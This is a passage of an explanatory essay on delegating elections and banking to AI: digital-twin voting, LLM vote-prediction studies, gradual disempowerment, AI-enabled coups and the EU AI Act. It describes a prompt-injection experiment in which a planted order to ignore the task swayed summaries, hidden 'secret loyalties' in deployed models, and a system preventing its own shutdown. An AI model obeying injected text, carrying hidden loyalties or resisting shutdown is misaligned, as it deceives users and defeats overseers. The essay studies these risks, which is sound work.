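Voter rolls go out of date, mainly because Americans move and no single office keeps track of them. Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues estimated in *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (2023) that 3% of US voters are registered in two states. Few of them vote twice, but the extra entries make the rolls harder to manage and give people a reason to distrust them.

Many offices are also short of experienced staff. North Carolina expected 27 of its county election directors to run their first presidential election in 2024, and low pay and heavier workloads were driving others out, according to Democracy NC's *2024 CBOE Report* (2025). An office like that can't investigate every entry by hand, so even a mostly wrong list can help if it directs staff to the few entries worth checking.

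People make mistakes in this work too. FactCheck.org noted that county officials had themselves registered some noncitizens by mistake. In South Carolina, a poll worker's mistake led a woman to sign beside her son's old registration, so he appeared to have voted in two states. Goel and colleagues estimated that at most one in 4,000 votes in 2012 was a double vote, and calculated that a clerical error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all of them. They also compared Philadelphia's poll books with its electronic records and found that about 1% of the people who had not signed in were recorded as voting.

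Better AI could reduce some of these errors. A learned model could take into account that two records for John Smith are more likely to belong to different people than two records that share a rare name. An AI agent could find the registration form that Lennon looked up and show it to a clerk before anyone blocked the voter. But no model can infer from an old immigration record alone that the person has since become a citizen, so somebody would still have to update the record or ask the voter.

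The clerk would also need enough time to disagree with the software. About 5% of North Carolina's voters usually vote by post in presidential elections. With the 2024 turnout of 5.8 million, software that flagged signatures at the pilot's rate would send county boards about 31,000 to review. At two minutes each, the reviews would take more than 1,000 hours of meetings. Since the pilot, the state has also shortened the time for counting postal ballots. A board that fell behind might start accepting the software's rejections, even though 97% of its rejections in the pilot were wrong.

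## Can an AI agent vote in a citizen's place?

In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed giving each citizen a digital twin, software that would vote on laws as that citizen would. He called the idea augmented democracy. Each twin would represent only one person, unlike AI Steve and the other software candidates, which were supposed to take everyone's views into account.

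### A senator for every citizen

Hidalgo began his talk with low turnout. Over 30 years, median turnout was 67% in presidential elections worldwide and 42% in elections to the European Parliament, and only 24% of New Yorkers had voted in their latest mayoral election. He also complained that a voter who likes a candidate's tax policy has to accept the candidate's other positions too. Citizens could avoid this by voting directly on bills, but few would have the time. The US Congress that sat in 2015 and 2016 considered more than 9,000 bills, or nearly 90 a week.

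A citizen would build her twin by giving it data such as her reading habits, social media activity and answers to psychological tests. She would then choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, and the twin would combine her data with the text of a bill to predict her vote. She could correct it when it was wrong. She could make it ask her before every vote (level 2 on the scale of delegation) or leave it on autopilot (level 3).

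Hidalgo was inconsistent about how much of politics twins should take over. In the talk, he suggested trying to "automate" politicians and imagined a senate with as many members as there are citizens. He also suggested that algorithms might later write laws designed to win a certain level of approval. The next year, in *Augmented Democracy*, a page of answers to common questions, he denied that he wanted to replace existing democracy. He proposed unofficial trials in which people could compare the twins' predicted vote on a bill with parliament's real one. He thought neither the public nor the technology was ready for more.

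He also described a "dial" between the two versions. If every twin copied the votes of its owner's elected representative, the outcome would be the same as today. Society could then let twins make a few decisions differently, and more if that went well.

### Predicting choices in Brazil

The main test of the idea is an experiment in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024), based on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had used a website to compare policy proposals two at a time and choose the one they preferred. The 67 proposals came from the candidates' programmes, and the data covered 267 people and 8,719 choices.

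Gudiño's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), describes how researchers trained six language models on data from half the participants and tested them on the other half. In each test, a model received a short description of a person (age, sex, education, location and political leaning) and predicted which of two proposals that person had chosen. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

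The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always prefer proposals from Lula, the left-wing candidate, and that conservatives always prefer those of his opponent, Jair Bolsonaro. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

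This baseline is fairly easy to beat. A harder one would predict that everyone picks the more popular proposal. If three quarters of people prefer cheaper medicines to a new transparency rule, that method is right 75% of the time on that pair without using any information about the individual voter. The test also used only a description of each person, so two left-wing graduates of the same age group, sex and city would have received the same "twin".

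The results for the whole group were stronger. Choices from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding the models' predictions for other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that language models could improve small opinion polls, which would be a level 1 (advice) use.

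The models are old now, and current ones with more data about each person would probably predict better. But the thesis, completed in 2026, presents this experiment as its evidence on individual voters and doesn't repeat it with newer models. It concludes that political decisions should not be delegated to autonomous AI.

### Agents for parties and for debates

In the thesis's second experiment, Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues built twins of political parties by creating an agent for each of 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes and speeches between 2003 and 2023. For each of 12 bills that later went to a popular vote, a mediating model drafted a party statement and revised it over five rounds of feedback from that party's agents. The researchers then measured how many of the party's internal factions each statement represented, using the party's own press release as the baseline.

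The AI statements did clearly better than the press releases on 10 of 12 bills for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist party Die Mitte, but only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But the agents that judged the AI statements had helped revise them, an advantage the press releases didn't have. The researchers checked the agents by comparing their ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and only 0.22 for the People's Party, so the agents seem to have represented some parties much better than others.

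Habermolt is a public website where AI agents take part in debates for real users. It had hosted 159 agents and 140 debates when Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) described it in *HABERMOLT*. An agent interviews its user, saves what it learns in a written profile, and then joins debates by itself. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the statements. A voting rule picks the winner from the rankings.

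Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a debate were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. They didn't measure how often an agent's opinion matched its user's own. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that agents often fill gaps in what they know about a user with the model's usual answer. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views.

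They also compared the website's way of choosing a joint statement with nine other methods, including a baseline in which one model reads all the opinions and writes the statement. Habermolt's statement represented the participants better than the baseline's in 62% of clear-cut comparisons according to one AI judge, and in 93% according to another. They did not ask any users to judge the statements.

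### How twins that are 90% accurate can pick the wrong winner

Suppose future twins are much better than those in Brazil and vote correctly 90% of the time. A million citizens choose between Ann and Bob, and 50.5% of them prefer Ann. The table shows the result if the twins' errors are random, and if they are slightly more common among Ann's supporters.

| | No errors | 10% errors on both sides | 11% for Ann's voters, 9% for Bob's |
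|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's supporters whose twins vote for her | 505,000 | 454,500 | 449,450 |
| Bob's supporters whose twins vote for Ann | 0 | 49,500 | 44,550 |
| Ann's total | 505,000 | 504,000 | 494,000 |
| Bob's total | 495,000 | 496,000 | 506,000 |
| Twins that vote correctly | 100% | 90% | 89.99% |

Random errors nearly cancel out, so Ann still wins by 50.4% to 49.6%. In the last column she loses by 49.4% to 50.6%, even though the twins are almost exactly as accurate. In general, if a share $s$ of voters prefer Ann, and twins err for a share $e_A$ of her voters and $e_B$ of Bob's, her measured share is

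$$s(1-e_A) + (1-s)\,e_B$$

With $e_B$ at 9%, Ann loses if $e_A$ exceeds about 9.8%. In a close race, a difference in error rates only about as large as the winning margin can change the result.

In the Brazilian experiment, all six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college graduates' choices more accurately than other people's. Gudiño-Rosero therefore argues that the question is whose twins are accurate. He also cites an earlier study in which language models best reproduced the opinions of young, low-income moderates with little education. Since the favoured group can change with the model and the task, officials couldn't assume they knew which group was favoured and correct for it.

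They could survey real voters to measure the bias. But to reliably detect a difference of 0.8 percentage points when errors are around 10%, they would need roughly 22,000 voters on each side to reveal how they would have voted, and an opinion poll that large could almost replace the twins.

Low and colleagues mention a better standard, from Jarrett and colleagues. Under it, an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. The twins in the last column fail this test despite their high accuracy.

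Random errors are also more harmful in small elections. In a town of 1,000 voters with the same 50.5–49.5 split, twins with a random 10% error rate would pick the wrong winner about a third of the time.

### What else could change a twin's vote

A citizen's twin might change its vote even if her views haven't changed. In Brazil, the models' predictions sometimes depended on which proposal came first, and in some cases they gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time. With randomness turned off, models without special training always picked the first option. Training on both orders helped, and switching between English and Portuguese barely changed the group results. Still, whoever wrote the question for a million twins would have some influence over their answers.

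Changing the model can also matter. LLaMA-2 was right about 7 percentage points more often than Falcon, another of the six models, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7% of choices. If a citizen's provider replaced one with the other, her twin would vote differently on some bills. She might not notice, because the provider could make the change in a routine update.

A twin also has to read text written by people with a stake in the outcome, including the bill itself, which exposes it to prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues tested such attacks on a related task, in which a model summarised the position of a group of about five people. The model worked from opinions the group had written in a British experiment on finding common ground. The researchers replaced one opinion with a hostile text, such as an order to ignore the task and support Scottish independence.

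Without defences, the attack changed the position in 57.9% of the summaries by LLaMA 3.1, a small model. Across all the models, evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable, and blunt orders worked better than emotional appeals. A detector caught over 99% of the hostile texts but only reduced the share of changed positions to 47.7%, partly because the model was bad at working out what the majority thought. Further defences, including training the model to count the opinions first, cut this to 20.2%, but they also changed about 15% of summaries when there was no attack.

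Larger models may be less vulnerable to hostile text, and summarising a group differs from casting one person's vote. But each hostile text in the British data could mislead only one group, whereas an instruction hidden in a bill would reach every twin that read it.

### The provider and the secret ballot

A company that supplied all the AI twins could decide a close election by changing very few votes. If Ann led Bob by 505,000 votes to 495,000, switching the votes of 1% of her supporters' twins would give Bob 5,050 more votes and a win by 100. An affected citizen who checked would see one odd vote and probably blame an ordinary error. An audit of the count would not reveal the switch.

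Hidalgo's answer is to have many providers. He compares his system to email, which nobody controls as a whole, and wants citizens to keep their data in personal stores and switch algorithms whenever they like. This would make deliberate fraud harder, but it would help less if the competing algorithms all ran on the same foundation model, as many competing banks' products do. The results from Habermolt are also discouraging. Users could bring outside agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were just as similar to one another, at 0.747.

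The secret ballot is harder to reconcile with twins. A voter in a booth leaves no record of her choice for a husband or an employer to check, but a twin is a permanent model of her politics. Anyone with a copy could ask it how she would vote on any subject, even one that had never come up. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government that became authoritarian could use such a system to monitor or control citizens.

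Hidalgo wants each twin's decisions to be visible only to its owner. But an owner who can see how her twin voted can also prove it to someone else, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent. Hiding the vote from her as well would leave her no way to catch the twin's mistakes. One partial solution would be to let her secretly change the vote until the deadline, so that anyone who paid for her vote could never be sure how it was finally cast. She would then have to watch her twin quite closely, though it was supposed to save her that work.

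### Can anyone predict consent?

Even a digital twin that predicted a citizen's vote perfectly would face an objection of principle. A bank might predict with complete accuracy that a customer will accept a mortgage, but she owes nothing until she signs. On this view, a correct prediction can't replace a citizen's vote either, because by voting she takes part in a decision and accepts some responsibility for it.

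In many cases, a citizen may also have no opinion yet for a twin to predict. Someone who has never thought about fishing quotas might form an opinion by reading the bill and arguing about it with a neighbour, and it might surprise her. Low and colleagues acknowledge that a central purpose of political debate is to change people's minds, and that the people are mostly absent while the agents debate in Habermolt.

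John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, developed a broader version of this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He asked whether algocracy, or government by algorithm, could be legitimate even if it made good decisions. For Danaher, legitimacy depends partly on whether people can take part in public decisions and understand how they are made. Algorithms can threaten both conditions. The better they perform, the stronger the reason to defer to them, and the less room people have to participate. Danaher considered resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, but doubted that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

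He was writing about public decisions in general, before anyone had built a twin from a language model. His criticism only partly applies to twins, because they are supposed to follow citizens' preferences instead of overruling them. But a citizen whose twin is on autopilot isn't participating in any ordinary sense and can't understand the decision. Gudiño-Rosero lists as one of the experiment's limitations that researchers don't thoroughly understand why a model picks one proposal over another.

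Delegation could also make it harder to assign blame. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, raises the concern that officials could escape accountability if nobody knows whether a person or a machine made the final decision. With twins, voters could escape it too. After a disastrous law, a citizen could blame her twin, the provider could blame the data she gave it, and there might be no politician to vote out.

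### Turnout, revocable delegation and advice

Hidalgo's best reply is that an AI agent would seldom replace a thoughtful citizen studying the bill, since most people have no direct say on legislation and many don't vote at all. Direct democracy without AI agents hasn't solved this. Madrid let residents decide how to spend up to €30 million, yet few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a website that asked citizens about bills before the senate received only a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade.

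This shows a gap in representation, but not that AI predictions of people's votes should fill it. If AI twins had voted on behalf of the 76% of New Yorkers who stayed at home, they would have outvoted the people who turned up by more than three to one. A twin might have helped some people who were too busy to vote. But others disliked every candidate or felt they knew too little to choose, and their twins would have voted even though they had decided not to.

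Defenders can also say that citizens already delegate. They elect representatives, who vote on thousands of bills without asking them, and nobody thinks this violates their consent. A twin could improve on this, because its owner could correct it or switch it off any day instead of waiting years for an election. If she knowingly appoints a twin and can dismiss it, she has consented to the arrangement even though she doesn't approve each vote. This is a strong answer to the mortgage example, since people can authorise someone else to sign for them.

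However, it depends on citizens using that control. Of 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the website, only 8 had ever revised one, even though the website emails users every week asking them to review what their agents did. Most may have been satisfied, but users who made corrections often found that the agent had overstated their views. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". Corrections affect only future debates, so users have to fix old opinions one by one. Gudiño-Rosero fears that people who trust their twins will gradually stop trying to understand what they are voting on, which would make them worse at noticing errors.

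AI agents need less supervision when they vote on low-stakes decisions. A club could let its members' agents choose the menu for its annual dinner, and an unhappy member could complain at the next meeting. Summerfield and colleagues cite a successful pilot in which AI agents voted on how to distribute food on behalf of the people affected, but they consider such proxies controversial where the stakes are high.

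Advisory twins avoid most of the objections in principle because citizens or their representatives still cast the votes. A twin could tell its owner which of this month's 400 bills she would probably care about, explain the arguments, and leave the decision to her. Hidalgo hoped that a newspaper or university might publish the predicted verdict of a "congress of avatars" to start a debate. Biased errors would still matter, because a headline that 51% of citizens oppose a bill can pressure a nervous lawmaker. But a parliament that doubted the figure could commission an ordinary poll, which might also show whose views the twins had got wrong.

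## Could control be taken back once it was given?

A citizen could dismiss her digital twin at any time, and a bank can in principle switch off its loan model. Most arguments for delegation assume that people will remain able to take back control, so a society could try an arrangement for a few years and drop it if it went badly. Some researchers think people could gradually lose this ability, even without any AI system misbehaving. Others think these researchers underestimate how hard people would fight to keep control.

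### Money and votes are how people correct other mistakes

If a hospital lets a bad AI system manage its appointments, patients can go elsewhere and voters can remove the minister who approved it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these remedies exit and voice. Exit usually depends on money, because a customer leaves one supplier by paying another, and elections are the most orderly form of voice.

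A fault in a system that runs payments or elections can also damage the means people would use to correct it. Residents can vote out a town council that buys faulty parking software, but if the faulty software counts the votes and keeps no paper record, a majority might vote against the council and never find out. A depositor who distrusts her bank's AI can move her savings elsewhere, unless that AI decides whether the transfer goes through.

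Most delegation in banks and election offices doesn't go this far. Depositors can still leave a bank whose loan model makes terrible decisions, and voters keep their power if a hand count can overrule the scanner. The tasks to worry about are the few that other corrections depend on, such as releasing payments, deciding who may vote and certifying the winner.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

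Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because firms and governments can't function without human work.
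3. If AI systems do that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a firm or government already gains by harming people, AI would help it do so more effectively.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it easier to lose influence in the others.
6. Eventually people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and might not be able to meet even their basic needs.

The second step matters most. People have some influence because others need their work, and this influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

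In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Most people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have to produce what people want. If AI does the work, most of that income goes to whoever owns the AI.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 400, but labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers now receive 80, so they are richer, but they direct a smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some necessities become unaffordable.

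People could still own shares or receive a basic income from the government. Their security would then depend on the state, which today relies on people for taxes, soldiers and staff. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Elections might continue, with votes counted honestly, while the winners relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

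Norway is a counterexample, since it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. The comparison therefore supports the argument somewhat, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would follow the same path.

Losses of human control over the economy and the state can reinforce each other. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying for laws that make replacement easier. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would also leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. If the government paid that income through accounts its own software controlled, it could cut off a critic's income in seconds.

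*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that this could begin long before AI replaces all human work. It describes "unauditable authority", in which existing oversight cannot cope because a system's decisions are too opaque, too numerous and too hard for outsiders to access. A court that can review 50 disputed voter registrations a week offers little protection if software makes 50,000 such decisions.

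### How an institution becomes dependent

Competition can push a bank into delegating more than it would like. If one bank approves a mortgage in five minutes and another takes four days, the slower one loses customers, even if its staff make slightly better decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing this pressure on 22 July 2025. Someone had told him that a bank without AI couldn't compete with a new one that used it for everything, and that if his bank didn't adopt it, the risk was that "we don't continue to exist as a business". The remark is second-hand, and Altman sells AI to banks. In the British survey, only 2% of firms had given agents broad autonomy, so competition has not yet forced most of them to give up much control.

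Election offices are under pressure from small budgets, legal deadlines and a public that wants results on election night, but not from competitors. A legislature can relieve that pressure by paying for more staff or allowing more time, whereas a single bank can't make its competitors slow down.

Staff may also lose the skill to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin before the software is good enough to replace them, because few people will spend years learning a job that AI may soon do, and few employers will pay to train them. Suppose a bank with 40 loan officers starts using AI for loan decisions, stops hiring, and loses 10% of its officers each year. After ten years it has about 14, and none has decided a loan unaided for a decade. Election clerks have even fewer chances to practise, since a county may hold only one or two elections a year.

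Kulveit and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it, though medicine provides some evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

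Once the skill has gone, going back costs more. The number of years before a return to human staff pays for itself is

$$\text{payback time} = \frac{\text{one-off cost of going back}}{\text{yearly losses avoided} - \text{extra yearly cost of staff}}$$

Suppose a bank's loan system makes mistakes that cost £3 million a year, and human staff would cost £2 million a year more than the software. Returning to human staff would then save £1 million a year. While experienced staff are still available, the switch costs £2 million and pays for itself in two years. Ten years later, the bank would have to recruit and train a new department for £20 million, which would take 20 years to recover, so a sensible manager keeps the faulty system. The bank has become dependent on the software without anyone deciding that it should. The manager's calculation leaves out losses that fall on customers.

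This kind of lock-in is common. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges and notes that people often stick with a technology because of coordination, past spending and routine, even when a better one is available. But some American banks are preparing for the problem by planning other ways to process loans in case they have to switch an AI agent off.

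### Control that nobody decides to hand over

At the same conference, someone asked Altman what worried him most. He feared that an enemy might misuse a superintelligent system before others could defend themselves and, to a lesser degree, that a system might prevent people from switching it off. He also feared that models might "kind of accidentally take over the world" without malice from anyone, because people had come to rely on advice they couldn't understand.

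Altman gave the example of a US president who can't understand the recommendations of a future ChatGPT-7 but can't do better than follow them. He said that following them might be right in each case, but society as a whole would have transferred much of its decision-making to the system.

Such a system could drift from level 1 to nearly level 4 on the scale of delegation without any change in the rules. Suppose a central bank's committee meets eight times a year and follows an AI recommendation at every meeting for five years. The committee still has all its legal authority, but a member who wants to dissent at the 41st meeting has to explain why her colleagues should trust her judgment over a system they have followed 40 times.

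Altman compared this to chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he said, a person choosing among a computer's suggestions could beat a person or a computer playing alone, but within two or three months the person was only making the computer's play worse. His timing is wrong, because teams of people and computers remained competitive for years after the match. Chess also differs from setting interest rates, because a chess player soon learns whether overruling the computer helped and a rate-setting committee doesn't. The committee could keep overruling a good system or obeying a bad one without discovering its mistake.

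This was a thought experiment, and Altman gave a reason to doubt it. He considered ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors but wouldn't trust it with his own health unless a human doctor was involved. Voters may likewise want a human involved in the presidency. In October 2025, Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he asks when a president or chief executive will be unable to do the job without heavy use of AI, but adds that this wouldn't mean having an AI chief executive.

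### Officials who can refuse an order

Altman and Kulveit describe a loss of control that benefits no one in particular. A few people could also use AI to take control for themselves. An off switch would not protect against this, because the people holding it would want the system to keep running.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this danger could arise. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in systems that a government then deploys. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack or build weapons.

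Giving AI systems control of banking or elections would reduce the number of people whose help a plotter needs. A president who wants to announce a false election result in a country with paper ballots and local counts needs many officials to cooperate, or at least stay silent. In January 2021 President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to find 11,780 votes, enough to reverse Trump's defeat there, and Raffensperger refused.

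Suppose a plan needs 200 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035$$

or about 1 in 28,500. If software does the officials' work and the plotter needs only five engineers, the chance is $0.95^{5}$, or about 77%.

Real officials don't decide independently. They may belong to the same party or fear the same punishment, and a leader can dismiss those likely to object, so the chance with 200 officials would be much higher than 1 in 28,500. Even so, a plotter would almost always rather need five people than 200. Similarly, employees at several banks would have to carry out an order to freeze an opposition party's accounts today, and one of them might call a lawyer or a journalist.

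Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find AI attractive because software that a government controls doesn't build its own power base or challenge orders out of conviction. Rama praised Diella for a similar reason, since a system without friends can't favour them. But replacing officials with such software also removes people who could refuse, on grounds of conscience, to take part in a crime.

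A defender of delegation could reply that people often obey criminal orders, while developers could train AI to refuse them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that won't help with a coup and are checked for secret loyalties. If this worked, every copy would refuse, which no civil service could guarantee. However, anyone able to retrain the model could remove the refusal from every copy at once, which a president can't do to 200 officials. The protection therefore depends on who may change the system and whether others would notice.

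### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as far too passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. People form opinions about a technology and organise for or against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than those earlier workers.

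Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and political systems, so one of them might restrict AI while another relied on it heavily. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause enough upheaval to change how people develop it, or whether they do. He calls this a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A failed revolt can also strengthen those in power. He accepts that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that people could still lose control permanently. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered resistance, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence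 policy and public opinion, and governments to use AI surveillance to stop protests early.

Voting machines provide better examples of people taking back control. Germany gave up its machines after the 2009 court ruling, which was fairly easy because most officials there still counted by hand. The Netherlands is a stronger example because most voters there had used machines for years. In 2008 its government decided to return to pencil and paper after campaigners showed that the machines were insecure.

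Both reversals involved simple machines and relied on courts, campaigners and governments that answered to voters. Other kinds of resistance also depend on payments or elections. Strikers have to live on savings, campaigners need donations, and an opposition party needs an honest vote count. Jedlička's objection is therefore more convincing while people still control payments and elections than after AI systems have taken them over.

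### The case that institutions will keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, that can transform society but that people can and should remain in control of. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, because someone has to turn each new capability into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators have to be satisfied. He and Kapoor also expect firms to want control out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

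Banks and election offices fit this account fairly well so far. Most British financial firms with agents use them to make recommendations, and North Carolina tested signature software without letting it affect any ballots. If adoption remains this slow, institutions will have many chances to notice problems while they still have experienced staff.

But slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because the scenario they describe is also slow. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Electricity took over many tasks, but it couldn't make a committee's decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also declines to predict much beyond the world its thesis describes, because it rejects scenarios of sudden progress and expects people to be better able to prepare once that world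 arrives. That is sensible, but it leaves the later stages of gradual disempowerment largely unaddressed.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism also depends on institutions that they consider weak. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They concede that governments have underinvested in it, and that decades of accumulated procedures have left the US government bad at ordinary policymaking. They were writing mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks, but a government that struggles to protect its computers might also struggle to maintain a manual alternative to an automated payment system.

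One drastic remedy is to give a government emergency powers over which AI models anyone may release. A strong argument against this is that the powers could become permanent. Anyone worried about AI-enabled coups should be wary of them too, because a few officials would control who has access to the most capable systems.

Narayanan also asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence, a question that evidence about AI's performance can't settle. Someone who thinks it comes from competence has a reason to hand over power as soon as AI governs better than people do, while someone who thinks it comes from procedures could accept somewhat worse decisions to keep the right to remove whoever made them.

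### Which premises can be tested?

The economic half of the argument depends on whether AI replaces most human work, and so far there is little sign of that. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than when he said it.

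These figures are evidence against rapid replacement but only weak evidence about the long run. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Rising wages today would therefore fit either view. The number of tasks that still require a person would be more informative.

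The table lists the main empirical premises and what could test them.

| Premise | What to measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The economy will stop needing most people's work | Labour's share of output, and the tasks only people can do | Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% |
| Institutions that keep people in charge will lose out | Whether banks with more human review lose customers | Mostly executives' fears |
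| Staff will lose the skill to take over | How well they work on days without AI | A fall among doctors, which may not apply to bank staff or clerks |
| Governments neglect citizens they don't need | How governments behave as their revenue shifts away from citizens | Some support from oil states, with Norway as an exception |
| People won't be able to reverse delegation | How often institutions give up automated systems, and at what cost | Germany and the Netherlands gave up voting machines |

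Kulveit and colleagues propose further measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. A bank regulator could start collecting both figures now. It could also ask banks how long they would need to resume a task by hand, and check their answers whenever a system failed. If that time grew from a day to several months, the regulator would know that control was becoming harder to take back, even if the system had never made a serious mistake.

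## Can human oversight and institutional checks make delegation safe?

Most rules on AI try to keep people in control by requiring a human overseer who watches the system and can overrule it. This works only if the overseer notices the system's mistakes, and experiments suggest that people miss many of them. Other checks, such as a cap on payments or a paper record of votes, depend less on one person's attention, but they also have drawbacks and gaps.

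### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) places heavy duties on uses it lists as high-risk. These include judging whether a person is creditworthy, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud, and influencing the outcome of an election or the way people vote. The election category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as campaign-planning software.

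The election entry covers a chatbot built to sway voters, but probably not software that counts ballots or flags names on a voter roll, because such software isn't intended to influence the outcome, even though an error in it could. The Act's list also exempts systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint check at a polling place.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance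 by their faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule does not apply to credit scores.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

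European borrowers have some protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (2016) generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Having an employee sign off on each score therefore might not exempt a bank from the rule.

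### Guidance for banks

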